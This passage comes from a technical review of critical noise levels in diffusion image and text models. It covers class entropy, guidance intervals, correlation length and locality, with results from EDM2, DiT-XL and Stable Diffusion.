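Real data behaved more like the tree. Sclocchi and colleagues tested text with a diffusion model that masks words and fills them in again, using 300 passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). With few words masked, isolated words changed. With about 60% masked, whole clusters changed together, and the correlation length and χ both peaked, the former at 7 to 8 tokens. Both declined with more masking.

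Each picture was divided into 7 × 7 patches, and each patch was represented by the output of CLIP's image network. The change in each patch's representation was measured using 344 ImageNet pictures with 128 reconstructions each. The susceptibility peaked between 0.6 and 0.7 of the total diffusion time (σ ≈ 6 to 12 on the linear schedule). The class similarity, averaged over 10,000 pictures, fell at about 0.6.

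### What a peak adds to a steep curve

The two-cluster model showed that how steep a curve of class against noise looks depends on the choice of time variable. Changing the time variable can also shift or stretch the peak in χ, but it cannot change the peak's height because it does not alter how many patches change together.

If many unrelated parts of a picture happened to change at about the same noise level, the curve could also be steep, but χ would stay near 1. A large χ means that the parts change jointly, as atoms do when a magnet forms. At many phase transitions, the peak of χ grows without limit as the system gets larger. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, accordingly describes the experiments on images and text as empirical confirmation of the predicted transition.

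That conclusion goes further than the measurements allow, because χ can also peak for images that have many classes but no tree. Suppose each of 49 patches changes with probability 0.3 if the class survives and 0.7 if it does not, and the patches are otherwise independent. χ is 1 at low noise, where every run keeps its class, and close to 1 at pure noise, where about one run in a thousand does. When half of the runs keep their class, χ is 8.7. This peak appears even if the fraction of runs that keep their class falls very gradually as noise increases. The Gaussian field has no classes, so it does not rule out this explanation.

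The correlation between patches falls with distance in the tree but not in the example without a tree, so measuring it at different distances would help separate the two cases. Sclocchi and colleagues find that it does fall with distance in images, most slowly near the peak, and they interpret the decline as a power law spanning the picture. But a 7 × 7 grid has too few distances to tell a power law from other smooth curves. CLIP's image network also combines information from all the patches, so a local change can affect the description of distant ones. For text, the longest blocks cover 7 or 8 of 128 tokens, which looks more like phrases changing together than whole passages.

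The fixed size of the models also makes it hard to tell whether a peak in susceptibility marks a phase transition. Any finite system has a finite susceptibility, and a peak in it is common. Even a single atom in an external field responds most strongly at some intermediate temperature, with no phase transition. The tree simulations pass the usual test for a transition, since the class curve steepens with every added level. The ImageNet experiments use only one size, and switching between ConvNeXt and ResNet changes only how the samples are measured. A proper test would require training comparable models at 64, 128 and 256 pixels, with patches the same number of pixels wide, and checking whether the peak grows taller and spans a smaller ratio of noise levels as resolution increases.

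*Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) also suggests caution about looking for an exact transition time. It examines a simpler case, grids of +1 and −1 pixels. At first the score spreads correlations between neighbouring pixels, and later it snaps the pixels to definite patterns. The changeover is continuous and, according to the paper, does not match the usual physical notion of a phase transition.

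### Classes that merge pair by pair

Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, look for transitions in the data instead of in reconstructions. They add noise to two classes and compare the covariance matrices, Σ₁ and Σ₂, of the noised images. Their normalised cross-fluctuation is

$$\mathcal M = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2^2)}},$$

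which measures how similar the two patterns of variation are. It is 1 when they have the same shape. Noise pushes every covariance towards the same featureless matrix, so $\mathcal M$ ends at 1 for any two classes. Applying this to many classes gives a tree of mergers, with similar classes joining at low noise and the last groups at high noise. Read backwards, it is a sequence of separations during generation.

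The jumps in this sequence come from a cut-off. Ramachandran and colleagues set $\mathcal M$ to exactly 1 once the largest eigenvalues of the two covariances differ by less than 1/400 of the largest eigenvalue in any clean class. With variance-preserving noise, that difference shrinks smoothly. If it starts at a fraction $r$ of the largest eigenvalue, the classes merge at

$$\sigma = \sqrt{400\,r - 1}.$$

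This gives σ ≈ 6.2 for $r = 0.1$ and 1.7 for $r = 0.01$. A cut-off of 1/100 would lower the first value to 3. Ramachandran and colleagues state that the threshold determines the transition, which differs from the traditional kind, so their title is not evidence of sharpening.

The covariance rule also fails for two clusters with different means and the same covariance, the case with which most of the theory began. Because their covariances are equal, the clusters are merged at every noise level under this rule, however far apart they are. The rule works for photographs to the extent that classes differ in how their images vary.

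The merger levels can still improve classification and image generation. A diffusion model can classify a picture by adding noise to it and checking which label helps most in removing the noise. Using Stable Diffusion, Ramachandran and colleagues left out the noise levels above the point where a class first merges with another. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.9% on ImageNet and from 82.9% to 86.2% on photographs of pets, so those high noise levels evidently added more error than information about the class. Ramachandran and colleagues also used the merger levels as limits for class guidance, which strengthens the label's influence, and FID on ImageNet improved from 3.22 to 2.86.

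### One window or a sequence

The average curve for ImageNet shows one steep drop, but the 1,000 classes probably do not all settle at the same noise level. Many of them are dog breeds, and a reconstruction that turns one breed into another barely changes most of the logits, so their similarity stays high. The drop near σ ≈ 3 to 6 is therefore more likely to mark the loss of the broad category, while the exact breed can still change at lower noise. Tests on single classes would show how much their timing differs, and the merger sequence of Ramachandran and colleagues suggests that it differs a good deal.

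The hierarchy theorem of Li and Chen allows for this order, with a separate window at each level, provided that groups lie much further apart than their members. In the Random Hierarchy Model, by contrast, only the top of the tree is lost just above the critical noise, and lower levels follow in turn as the noise rises. The distance above the critical noise at which a level is lost grows by a constant factor with each step down the tree, so the upper levels are lost in quick succession near the critical point and the bottom ones over a wide range of noise. The model therefore has a single phase transition, at the root, and the levels near the data are lost gradually. The smooth early-layer curves and steep logit curve on ImageNet are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with a set of ordinary crossovers at neighbouring noise levels.

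## Class entropy and limited guidance in EDM2 and Stable Diffusion

Average curves for ImageNet don't show whether a tiger shark and a paintbrush become fixed at the same noise level. Handke and colleagues measured the timing for each class in a trained ImageNet model and for individual phrases in a text-to-image model. They also used the measurement to study guidance, which most image generators use to strengthen the effect of a label or prompt. Guidance often works best within a limited range of noise levels, but that range is not necessarily the critical window.

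### How the uncertainty about the class falls

Class entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the final class, depends on the probability $P(k\mid x)$ that the noisy sample $x$ will end in class $k$:

$$H(\sigma) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,\ln P(k\mid x),$$

where the average runs over noisy samples at level σ. For 1,000 equally common classes, $H$ is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 in pure noise, and it falls to zero once every sample has committed.

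Handke and colleagues derive a formula for its rate of change. In terms of the denoiser output, it becomes

$$\frac{dH}{d\ln\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x\mid c) - D(x)\|^2.$$

Here $c$ is the class of the sample, and $D(x\mid c)$ is the average of the possible originals within that class. The formula compares a model's prediction with the label to its prediction without it. That difference has two factors:

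$$D(x\mid c) - D(x) = P(\text{not } c\mid x)\,\bigl[D(x\mid c) - D(x\mid \text{not } c)\bigr].$$

At high noise, the other classes are still plausible, but the two averages in the bracket differ by much less than σ. At low noise, the averages differ clearly, but the probability in front is almost zero. Class entropy therefore falls mainly at intermediate noise levels. For the two data points at +1 and −1, the rate of decrease peaks at σ ≈ 0.8 and stays above half its peak from σ ≈ 1.7 down to 0.5, a 3.5-fold fall in noise.

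The rate, added up over ln σ, must equal the entropy at the start, which is 0.69 for two equally common classes and 6.9 for 1,000. So with more classes, the label has to make a bigger difference to the predictions overall. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, found this pattern in three versions of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, trained on 2, 500 and 1,000 ImageNet classes. With more classes, the gap between the scores with and without the label was larger and lasted longer.

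The full class entropy combines the uncertainty from many choices. In a mixture of four Gaussians arranged as two pairs, Handke and colleagues find that it falls in two steps, one for the pair and one for the member of the pair. With 1,000 classes, such steps overlap. To isolate one choice, they split classes into two groups, such as cats and dogs or one class and all the others, and measure only the uncertainty about the group, which is at most ln 2.

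### Class probabilities from two predictions

An image model outputs denoised images, not class probabilities, so Handke and colleagues recover the probabilities with a method from *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024). The method updates the odds between two groups, A and B, at every step of a run.

Suppose the stochastic sampler moves the sample to a new position $x'$. Given the label of group A, the network predicts that $x'$ should lie near $\mu_A$, and given the label of group B, near $\mu_B$. The sampler adds noise of variance $v$ around the predicted position, so the log-odds change by

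$$\frac{\|x'-\mu_B\|^2 - \|x'-\mu_A\|^2}{2v}.$$

If $x'$ lands closer to A's prediction, the odds shift towards A. Each noisy sample depends only on the one before it, so the changes in log-odds add up along the run. When σ falls by 1% in one step and the two denoiser outputs differ by σ, the log-odds move by only 0.01 on average, while going from even odds to 99% certainty takes a total change of 4.6.

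Handke and colleagues run generation many times for each group, compute the entropy of the two probabilities at every noise level, and average it over the runs. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same probability update to decide how strongly to guide each sample during generation.

### Tiger sharks early, paintbrushes late

The ImageNet experiments used EDM2-XS, the smallest of a family of models that generate 512 × 512 images from a compressed code, so its noise levels cannot be compared with those of models that work directly on pixels. For each class, Handke and colleagues measured how fast the uncertainty between that class and all the others fell. They generated 3,000 samples for each of three highlighted classes and 300 for each of the rest.

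Most classes had a curve with one peak, in a common middle range of noise levels. The curve for tiger sharks was broader and peaked at higher noise, and so earlier in generation. The curve for paintbrushes peaked at much lower noise. Handke and colleagues suggest that some classes are identifiable from coarse properties of the image and others from fine detail. A shark in a large area of blue water would fit this explanation, but they did not test what determines a particular class's timing.

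ImageNet therefore has no single critical window that applies to every class, although many classes have windows that largely coincide.

These curves do not quite measure commitment, because Handke and colleagues start from even odds. One class makes up only a thousandth of ImageNet, so the true starting odds are 999 to 1 against it, but with those odds runs from the class itself would hardly affect the average. Starting from even odds, evidence of 100 to 1 in favour of the class gives a probability of 99%, whereas with the true odds it would give 9%. Reaching 99% from the true odds takes 2.5 times as much log-evidence, which in the two-cluster model accumulates only when the noise is lower by a further factor of about 1.6.

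The even odds also hide confusion between similar classes. If a noisy sample is equally likely to be a husky or a malamute and cannot be anything else, the probability of "husky" is ½. But the sample is 500 times more likely under the husky class than under the average of all 1,000 classes, so the method, starting from even odds, would assign "husky" a probability of 99.8%. The published curves therefore show when a class becomes distinguishable from ImageNet as a whole, and the choice between similar classes could remain open for longer. The two-group method could measure that choice directly by comparing huskies with malamutes.

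Handke and colleagues also use the unconditional prediction in place of a prediction for "all other classes", which would require a separate model. The unconditional prediction includes the class itself, but with a weight of one in a thousand, this only caps the probability at 99.9%. In tests on Gaussian mixtures with 200 classes, the substitution had a negligible effect. Using even odds caused the largest error, which shrank as the dimension grew to 128 and did not move the point where the entropy vanished. On EDM2-XS, using even odds changed the shape of the curves but not their general position. The substitution requires the unconditional network to generate the classes in the right proportions.

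Errors in the network are harder to rule out. A run for class A follows the network's prediction for A, so $x'$ is on average closer to that prediction than to any other. Any difference between the prediction for A and another prediction therefore counts as evidence for A, even if it comes from a mistake in one of them. These mistakes accumulate over the run and can make a class appear settled too early. The original method includes a small offset and a damping factor against random fluctuations. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) criticises the method's use in guidance because the guidance strength becomes extremely sensitive to errors when the probability is close to 1. It also points out that for text prompts, "everything except this concept" is not a single coherent class.

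### Wall colour before a cat

For text prompts, Handke and colleagues avoided that last difficulty by comparing two specific prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compared "A wooden chair" with the same prompt plus one addition, such as blue walls, a black-and-white style, a window or a cat, using 400 samples per curve and 100 steps per sample. The uncertainty about blue walls and about black and white fell early and quickly. The uncertainty about the window fell later, and that about the cat later still.

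Two other base prompts, a sports car and a portrait of an orange cat, gave a similar order. Snow or a black-and-white style came early, and a hat or a cat on top of the car came late. But in Li and Chen's experiment with cars, colour came after size and background. Both results may be explained by the area a feature covers mattering more than whether it is a colour or an object. The paint on a car covers less of the picture than a wall does.

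The evidence is limited because Stable Diffusion 1.5 often leaves out parts of a prompt. In one failed example, the cat never appeared, so the curve could not show when the model generated it. Handke and colleagues checked the images by eye and chose prompts that the model followed well. Adding a phrase can also change more of the picture than intended, and the curve then includes those changes. When the team repeated the chair experiment on the stronger Stable Diffusion XL, the curves were smoother and the images matched the prompts more reliably.

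### Guidance in a limited interval

Classifier-free guidance replaces the denoiser output with

$$D_w(x) = D(x\mid c) + (w-1)\,\bigl[D(x\mid c) - D(x)\bigr].$$

At $w = 1$, this is the ordinary prediction for the label or prompt. A larger $w$ pushes the sample further from the prediction without the label, which makes the images crisper and more typical of the label but less varied. The difference in brackets also appears in the rate of change of class entropy, so one might expect guidance to matter most where class entropy falls fastest.

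By convention, the guidance weight $w$ stays constant throughout a run. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) applied guidance only between two noise levels and searched for the best weight and limits. They scored the results with FID and with FD-DINOv2, which computes the same kind of distance using features from another image network, DINOv2. Lower scores are better on both. The last row of the table gives the results of the same kind of search by Handke and colleagues.

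| Model (ImageNet, 512 pixels) | FID, guidance throughout | FID, best interval | Interval in σ | FD-DINOv2, guidance throughout | FD-DINOv2, best interval | Interval in σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 | 0.28 to 2.90 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 0.60 to 5.00 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.19 to 1.61 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 0.60 to 5.00 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 0.34 to 1.02 | 52.0 | 43.9 | 0.45 to 1.23 |
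| EDM2-XS (Handke and colleagues) | 4.96 | 3.55 | 0.27 to 1.50 | 101.2 | 87.8 | 0.93 to 5.28 |

The score of 1.40 was a record at the time, and that model needed guidance in only 6 of its 32 steps. The upper noise limit of the guidance interval matters most, because guidance at high noise pushes the images for a prompt towards a few similar compositions and oversaturates the colours. Guidance at low noise makes little difference, so switching it off there mainly saves computation. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues halved or doubled the number of steps for EDM2-S, the best interval stayed the same. Testing guidance one step at a time consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it builds up over several steps.

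Later work reproduced the gain for models with class labels, but not reliably for text prompts. In the final version of *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026), limiting guidance to an interval improved FID from 2.29 to 1.87 on EDM2-S and from 2.27 to 1.97 on DiT-XL/2. One text-to-image model improved from 5.20 to 5.00, and another stayed at 8.58. In the 2025 version, a third text-to-image model did better with guidance throughout sampling. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the interval for Stable Diffusion XL, from σ = 5.42 to 0.28, by looking at the images, so that result has no score.

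### Why guidance should do little after commitment

The two-factor formula for $D(x\mid c) - D(x)$ implies that guidance stops acting once the class is certain. For a typical sample from the two clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with μ = $s$ = 1, the probability of the other cluster is 12% at σ = 100, about 2 in 100,000 at σ = 43, and below $10^{-80}$ at σ = 10. The details within a cluster form only around σ = 1, long after guidance has faded.

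Guidance does displace the sample before that. In the theory of Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues, which assumes an exact score and the stochastic sampler, the sample later forgets this displacement. If guidance stops at noise level σ and leaves the sample displaced by δ along the line between the centres, the displacement at the end of the run is

$$\delta\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

A displacement of 100 units at σ = 100 shrinks to 0.01 units, a hundredth of the cluster's width. In the limit of infinite dimension, the guided sampler produces exactly the right distribution for any guidance weight.

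The damage remains in low dimension. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues simulated two clusters in 16 dimensions with $s = 2$ and very strong guidance ($w = 9$). Correct samples would lie at an average distance of 4 along the line between the centres, with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the results of stopping guidance at different noise levels.

| Guidance stops at | Mean (correct: 4) | Standard deviation (correct: 2) |
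|---|---|---|
| never | 5.56 | 1.68 |
| σ ≈ 1.7 | 5.51 | 1.74 |
| σ ≈ 3.9 (speciation time) | 5.29 | 1.87 |
| σ ≈ 24 | 4.12 | 1.98 |

They conclude that guidance should be switched off before the speciation time. They also propose multiplying the guidance term by a power of its size, so that it weakens as the conditional and unconditional predictions converge. This scaling improved FID from 2.29 to 1.93 on EDM2-S.

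This result depends on the number of classes. *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to $M = e^{\beta d}$ randomly placed clusters. If $M$ grows more slowly than exponentially with $d$, the distortion still vanishes in high dimension. If β stays fixed as $d$ grows, the clusters separate at a noise level comparable to their own width, and too little of the run remains for the displacement to fade. For labels that vary continuously, the distortion remains in any dimension.

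Ventura and colleagues argue that real prompts belong to the exponential case, because combining three to five of ImageNet's roughly 1,000 concepts gives an enormous number of prompts. But with the 16,384 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent code, even $10^{15}$ prompts give a β of only 0.002. The effective dimension of images is probably much smaller, which would make β larger. Their more general explanation, that distortion arises when classes overlap, does not depend on the number of prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they found that stronger constant guidance shifted the average image features and made the images for each prompt more alike.

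### Theory and experiment disagree about high noise

According to the theory, guidance at high noise is harmless and should stop before samples commit to a class or mode, but in experiments, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that high-noise guidance is the harmful part.

One reason is that the theory models each class as a single round cluster, with no separate modes inside it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional class that has two peaks. With $w = 6$ at all noise levels, guidance pushed the samples far out early in the run, and one of the peaks almost vanished from the output. Switching guidance off at high noise restored it. Later steps cannot undo an early displacement that has already determined the mode within the class, such as which kind of castle an image will show.

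The sampler is another difference. Forgetting relies on fresh noise, which a deterministic sampler does not add. In the cluster model, such a sampler reduces a displacement only by the factor $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, so the 100 units above shrink to 1 unit, the full width of the cluster. The EDM2 experiments of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used a deterministic sampler. The sampler cannot be the whole explanation, because limited guidance also helped DiT-XL/2, which used a stochastic sampler.

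Ventura and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse of the limited interval, with strong guidance at high noise and negative guidance at the end, which pushes back towards the unconditional prediction. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 prompts and 20 images each, negative guidance over 50–70% of the steps gave images that were more varied than those from standard methods and matched the prompts about as well. They measured similarity and spread in image features rather than FID, and describe the test as a demonstration rather than a full evaluation.

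### Is the best interval the critical window?

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggested that a later study compare their guidance interval with the speciation interval of Biroli and colleagues. Some evidence suggests that the two intervals match. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues proposed a rule that starts guidance when the gap between the conditional and unconditional scores exceeds its average over the run, and stops it when the gap peaks. On ImageNet, this rule did almost as well as a full search, with an FID of 2.01 against the search's 1.97 on DiT-XL/2, and 1.70 against 1.69 on EDM2-S. On the text-to-image models, it did slightly worse than the searched interval.

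For EDM2-XXL, the best upper limit of the guidance interval is σ = 1.61 by FID and σ = 5.00 by FD-DINOv2. The noise levels at which a model's samples commit cannot depend on the metric used to evaluate them, so the two intervals cannot both be the critical window.

Handke and colleagues measured class entropy in EDM2-XS with guidance applied only in the interval that optimizes FID or the one that optimizes FD-DINOv2. The FID interval begins at σ = 1.50, by which point most classes have lost most of their entropy, and guidance there hardly changed the entropy curves. The FD-DINOv2 interval begins at σ = 5.28, when the class is still undecided. Guidance there made entropy fall at higher noise for most classes, so samples committed earlier. The effect was strongest for classes whose own critical window overlaps the interval, such as the tiger shark, and mostly absent for classes decided at low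 noise.

Some of that shift comes from the method itself. A guided step moves the sample further towards the class prediction, so for a given gap between the two predictions, the log-odds grow $2w-1$ times as fast, or five times as fast at $w = 3$. Handke and colleagues also point out that the entropy they compute under guidance is strictly a cross-entropy, because the samples come from the guided sampler and the odds from the unguided model. Their result therefore mainly shows where the label still makes a difference, and gives only a rough estimate of how much earlier samples commit.

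The FD-DINOv2 interval is the better candidate for the critical window. Its upper limit is between 5.0 and 5.3 in all three EDM2 models despite their very different sizes, as one would expect of a property of the data. The FID limit varies from 1.5 to 2.9. The match is still incomplete, because guidance throughout the run shifted even more of the entropy drop to high noise, so the label already matters above the upper limit. But guidance throughout the run also gave a worse FD-DINOv2 score than the limited interval, 101.2 against 87.8. The best interval therefore seems to leave out the noisiest part of the window, where guidance reduces variety too much.

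The FID result is harder to explain, because if the label were already certain, exact $D(x\mid c)$ and $D(x)$ would be equal and guidance would change nothing. Handke and colleagues suggest that guidance refines features within the class, but in an exact model it could not do that either. One possibility is that close relatives, such as the husky and the malamute, are still undecided at σ = 1.5, which the even starting odds would hide. Another is that the two predictions differ because the networks make different errors, some of which guidance corrects. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues suspect that imperfect scores explain the practical benefits of guidance, which their theory cannot explain. They also cite a method that replaces the unconditional model with a smaller, less-trained version of the conditional one and improves quality without reducing variety. Both models receive the class label,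 so the gain cannot come from determining the class.

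## Long-range structure in images: EDM2, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3

The eigenvalue rule, the cloning probability and the class entropy do not depend on where pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of every training image in the same way would leave their values unchanged. Trained image networks are sensitive to pixel position, because they combine neighbouring pixels more readily than distant ones. Two recent lines of research use this to look instead for a critical noise level at which distant parts of an image affect each other.

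### Instability in a local network

In the two-cluster model, the centre becomes unstable along the line between the classes. Ambrogioni argues in the 2026 study of pattern formation that a convolutional network generally cannot reproduce such an instability. Each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood, and the same rule applies at every position, so the network's response to a small disturbance of a uniform grey image is a convolution. The disturbances that a convolution rescales without changing their shape are waves, in which brightness varies as a sine across the picture. The instability therefore has to start with such waves, whatever the training images show.

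The simplest example has two training images, one with every pixel at +1 and one with every pixel at −1. Let the network use only the square of $n$ pixels around each position. The best such network has the denoiser output

$$D_i = \tanh\!\left(\frac{a\,S_i}{1-a^2}\right),$$

where $a$ is the signal factor and $S_i$ is the sum of the noisy values in the square around pixel $i$. For $n = 1$ this is the two-point model again. Near the grey image, a wave with frequency $k$ grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to

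$$\lambda(k) = \frac12 - \frac{1}{1-a^2} + \frac{a^2}{(1-a^2)^2}\sum_{u}\cos(k\cdot u),$$

where $u$ runs over the positions in the square. The sum is close to $n$ for a wave much longer than the square, and much smaller for a short wave, whose peaks and troughs cancel. The longest waves therefore lose their stability first, when $a^4 + 2na^2 - 1 = 0$. For $n = 1$ this gives σ ≈ 1.19, as before, and for a square of 5 × 5 pixels it gives σ ≈ 7.0.

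The critical noise level grows with image size in a network that uses the whole image, but in this local network it depends only on the size of the neighbourhood and is about $\sqrt{2n}$. Distant regions of a large image are denoised from separate sets of pixels, so they can end up with different signs, and the image breaks up into light and dark domains.

Ambrogioni simulated a richer version on an 80 × 80 grid, using a set of 5 × 5 patterns with 90% of the weight on the two uniform ones. The correlation length, roughly the distance over which pixels tend to have the same sign, was near zero at high noise and grew fastest near the predicted noise level. In a control that used the exact score of two fixed striped images, the long waves did not soften, and only the direction between the two images became unstable.

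The size of the first domains depends on how fast the noise falls. Long waves respond more and more slowly as the noise nears the threshold, so the sampler crosses it before they can adjust. Ambrogioni takes a formula for this from Kibble–Zurek theory, which describes materials cooled through a phase transition at a finite speed. If the noise falls ten times more slowly, the correlation length at the crossing should be 1.78 times as long. At three speeds, the predicted lengths were 9.0, 11.3 and 16.0 pixels, and the simulated lengths were 9.0, 10.1 and 15.6.

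Those runs were far from ordinary generation. The noise level fell at least 10,000 times more slowly than in a real sampler, and the variance of the fresh noise was 25,000 times smaller. With a hundred times more fresh noise, still far less than a real sampler adds, the measured length was 6.1 pixels, compared with a predicted 9.0. The formula therefore supports the mechanism in the simple model, but it does not predict the sizes of features in generated photographs.

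### Correlation length in EDM2

Ambrogioni then made similar measurements on a trained EDM2 model that generates 64 × 64 images directly in pixels. Eight deterministic runs with the label "golden retriever" went from σ = 80 to 0.002. Within a limited range of noise levels, the correlation length of the brightness rose quickly and the network resisted long waves much less than short ones, which is the softening that the theory predicts. A small network trained on Fashion-MNIST behaved similarly. The study marks the critical level for EDM2 on its plots but gives no σ for it, so it can't be compared directly with the other cases.

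These runs probably settled the layout in this range, such as where the dog is and where the background begins. The class was already fixed, because the runs received it at the start.

The growth in correlation length is weak evidence for an instability, because the correlation between pixels also grows when one gradually removes the noise from any noisy photograph. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* describes the early part of a deterministic run with a diffusion equation, in which the information that two pixels share spreads as in Brownian motion. The derivation rescales the whole image to remove the term that makes Ambrogioni's long waves unstable, and this rescaling leaves every correlation unchanged. Correlations therefore spread in the same way at this early stage of a deterministic run whether or not the grey image has become unstable.

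The softening of long waves is a more specific sign, but Ambrogioni locates it indirectly, from a length fitted to the ratio between the network's responses to waves of different frequencies. He warns that a peak in this length does not prove that any wave has become unstable. EDM2 also contains attention layers, which connect distant positions directly, so the theory of local networks applies to it only loosely. Ambrogioni expects finite crossovers in real models rather than true phase transitions.

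### Guidance pulses

If samples are especially easy to influence at the critical level, a short burst of guidance should have the most effect there. Ambrogioni tested this on EDM2 with ten ImageNet classes, comparing a strong, narrow pulse of classifier-free guidance around the estimated critical level with a pulse of the same strength and width at a random level. Each condition had 40 images per class. A DINOv2-based classifier recognised the intended class better after the critical pulse in almost all ten classes.

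The random pulses were a weak baseline because their centres were spread evenly over σ from 0.002 to 80. About 94% of them fell above σ = 5, where a 64-pixel picture is mostly noise. Many may also have had no effect. With 64 steps on this sampler's schedule, neighbouring steps are about 0.3 apart at σ = 2 and almost 4 apart at σ = 40, so a pulse one unit wide would cover three or four steps at the lower level and usually miss every step at the higher one. Ambrogioni acknowledges that pulses of equal width may not give equal exposure, and that a stronger claim would need a scan over noise levels. The experiment shows that timing matters, but any pulse at moderate noise might have beaten the random ones.

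### When denoising needs distant pixels

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, look for the transition in the data instead of the network. They take a single pixel $A$, a ring $B$ of width $r$ around it, and the rest of the picture, $C$. The conditional mutual information

$$I(A:C\mid B) = H(AB) + H(BC) - H(ABC) - H(B),$$

where $H$ is entropy, measures how much the distant pixels add to what the ring already reveals about $A$. If it is zero, the score at $A$ depends only on $A$ and $B$, so a network that uses nothing else can denoise that pixel perfectly. If it is small, so is the error. For one noising step, the squared total variation distance between the true distribution and the one that a local denoiser recovers is at most $I(A:C\mid B)$.

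In a clean picture, a pixel's neighbours almost determine its value, so distant pixels add little information. In pure noise, all pixels are independent. Distant pixels can matter only at intermediate noise levels, where the neighbours are too noisy to determine the pixel's value but the picture as a whole still contains useful information, such as which digit it shows.

Ordinary correlation between two pixels would not show this effect, because it can only fall as noise increases, whereas conditional mutual information can rise. Suppose $A$ and $C$ are independent random bits and $B$ is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. No two of the three bits are correlated, but $B$ and $C$ together determine $A$.

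Hu and colleagues trained networks to estimate this quantity on MNIST and found that it peaked at $t$ between 0.3 and 0.4. Their noisy image is $(1-t)x_0 + tz$, so σ = $t/(1-t)$ and the peak lies between σ ≈ 0.43 and 0.67. The peak for Fashion-MNIST was in the same range. To check the result, they built image generators from two kinds of denoiser, a global one that uses the whole image and a local one that uses only pixels within a distance of 3. When they used the global denoiser between σ = 0.25 and 1 and the local one elsewhere, the digits looked as good as those of an ordinary model. When they swapped the two denoisers, many digits were unrecognisable.

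This critical range lies at lower noise than the range where classes separate. The eigenvalue rule predicts that a pair of MNIST digits with pixels from −1 to 1 separates at σ ≈ 2.6. Even if the pixels in the other study run only from 0 to 1, which would double its noise levels on this scale, its peak would still lie below σ = 1.4. Hu and colleagues do not settle whether the two transitions coincide in real data.

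Part of the gap may come from measuring one pixel at a time. In the two-cluster model with tight clusters, distant pixels can help with $A$ only by revealing the cluster, and one noisy pixel holds at most $\mu^2/2\sigma^2$ units of information about the cluster. At σ = μ√d, where the clusters separate, this limit is $1/(2d)$, or about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of MNIST. In a clean digit, the rest of the picture holds about 1.05 units of information about the central pixel. The test would therefore barely register the noise level at which samples choose a cluster, even though all the pixels together determine that choice. The experiment with two denoisers has a similar limitation, because 64 generated digits could all look fine but still occur in the wrong proportions.

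Other work also suggests that locality breaks down only under certain conditions. *Localized Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that noising approximately preserves local structure, but the proof assumes log-concave data, which have a single peak and so no separate classes. In the paper's test on data with two peaks, the model needed a larger neighbourhood when the peaks were less well separated.

Hu and colleagues call the change at the critical level a phase transition, but they don't mean symmetry breaking. They define two distributions as belonging to the same phase if local noising turns one into the other and local denoising can retrace the same path. Under this definition, whether a run meets a transition depends on the type of noise as well as on the data. Flipping each bit in a string of zeros independently with probability ½ makes the string completely random, and no long-range dependence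 appears on the way. If neighbouring pairs are flipped first, the string passes through a state that is random except that the number of ones is even. Recovering a bit from that state requires knowing all the others. However, Hu and colleagues used a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, so they could not test whether the range of dependence grows without limit, as their definition of a transition requires.

### The same question in two large models

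*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, by Yifan Zhang and colleagues, examines whether the two transitions coincide in large image generators. It covers DiT-XL, trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a text-to-image model that Zhang's team ran at 512 × 512. Both are transformers, which divide the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and use attention to let each patch draw on all the others.

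Zhang and colleagues made a local denoiser by restricting the attention of the existing network, without training a new one. Each patch could attend only to patches within distance $r$, but still received the label or prompt. When they used the restricted DiT-XL with $r = 3$ for the whole run to generate a golden retriever, it produced several small dogs that merged smoothly into each other.

The researchers then applied four kinds of test, most of them with golden retrievers.

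- They measured the gap between the network's scores with and without the label, and the gap between its scores with full and restricted attention, at every noise level.
- They added noise to generated images, denoised them without a label and checked with the classifier ResNet-50 whether the class had changed.
- They supplied the label only during an interval of length 0.1 in $t$ and moved that interval along the run.
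- They allowed full attention only during an interval of length 0.4 and moved that interval too.

DiT-XL uses the schedule of Ho and colleagues. If $t$ is the step number divided by 1000, the model's results convert as follows.

| Test on DiT-XL | Result in $t$ | Result in σ |
|---|---|---|
| largest gap between scores with and without the label | about 0.2 | 0.7 |
| largest gap between full and restricted attention | about 0.2 | 0.7 |
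| class errors jump after noising and denoising | about 0.5 | 3.4 |
| best short interval for the label | about 0.4 to 0.5 | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| best interval for full attention | about 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 6.1 |

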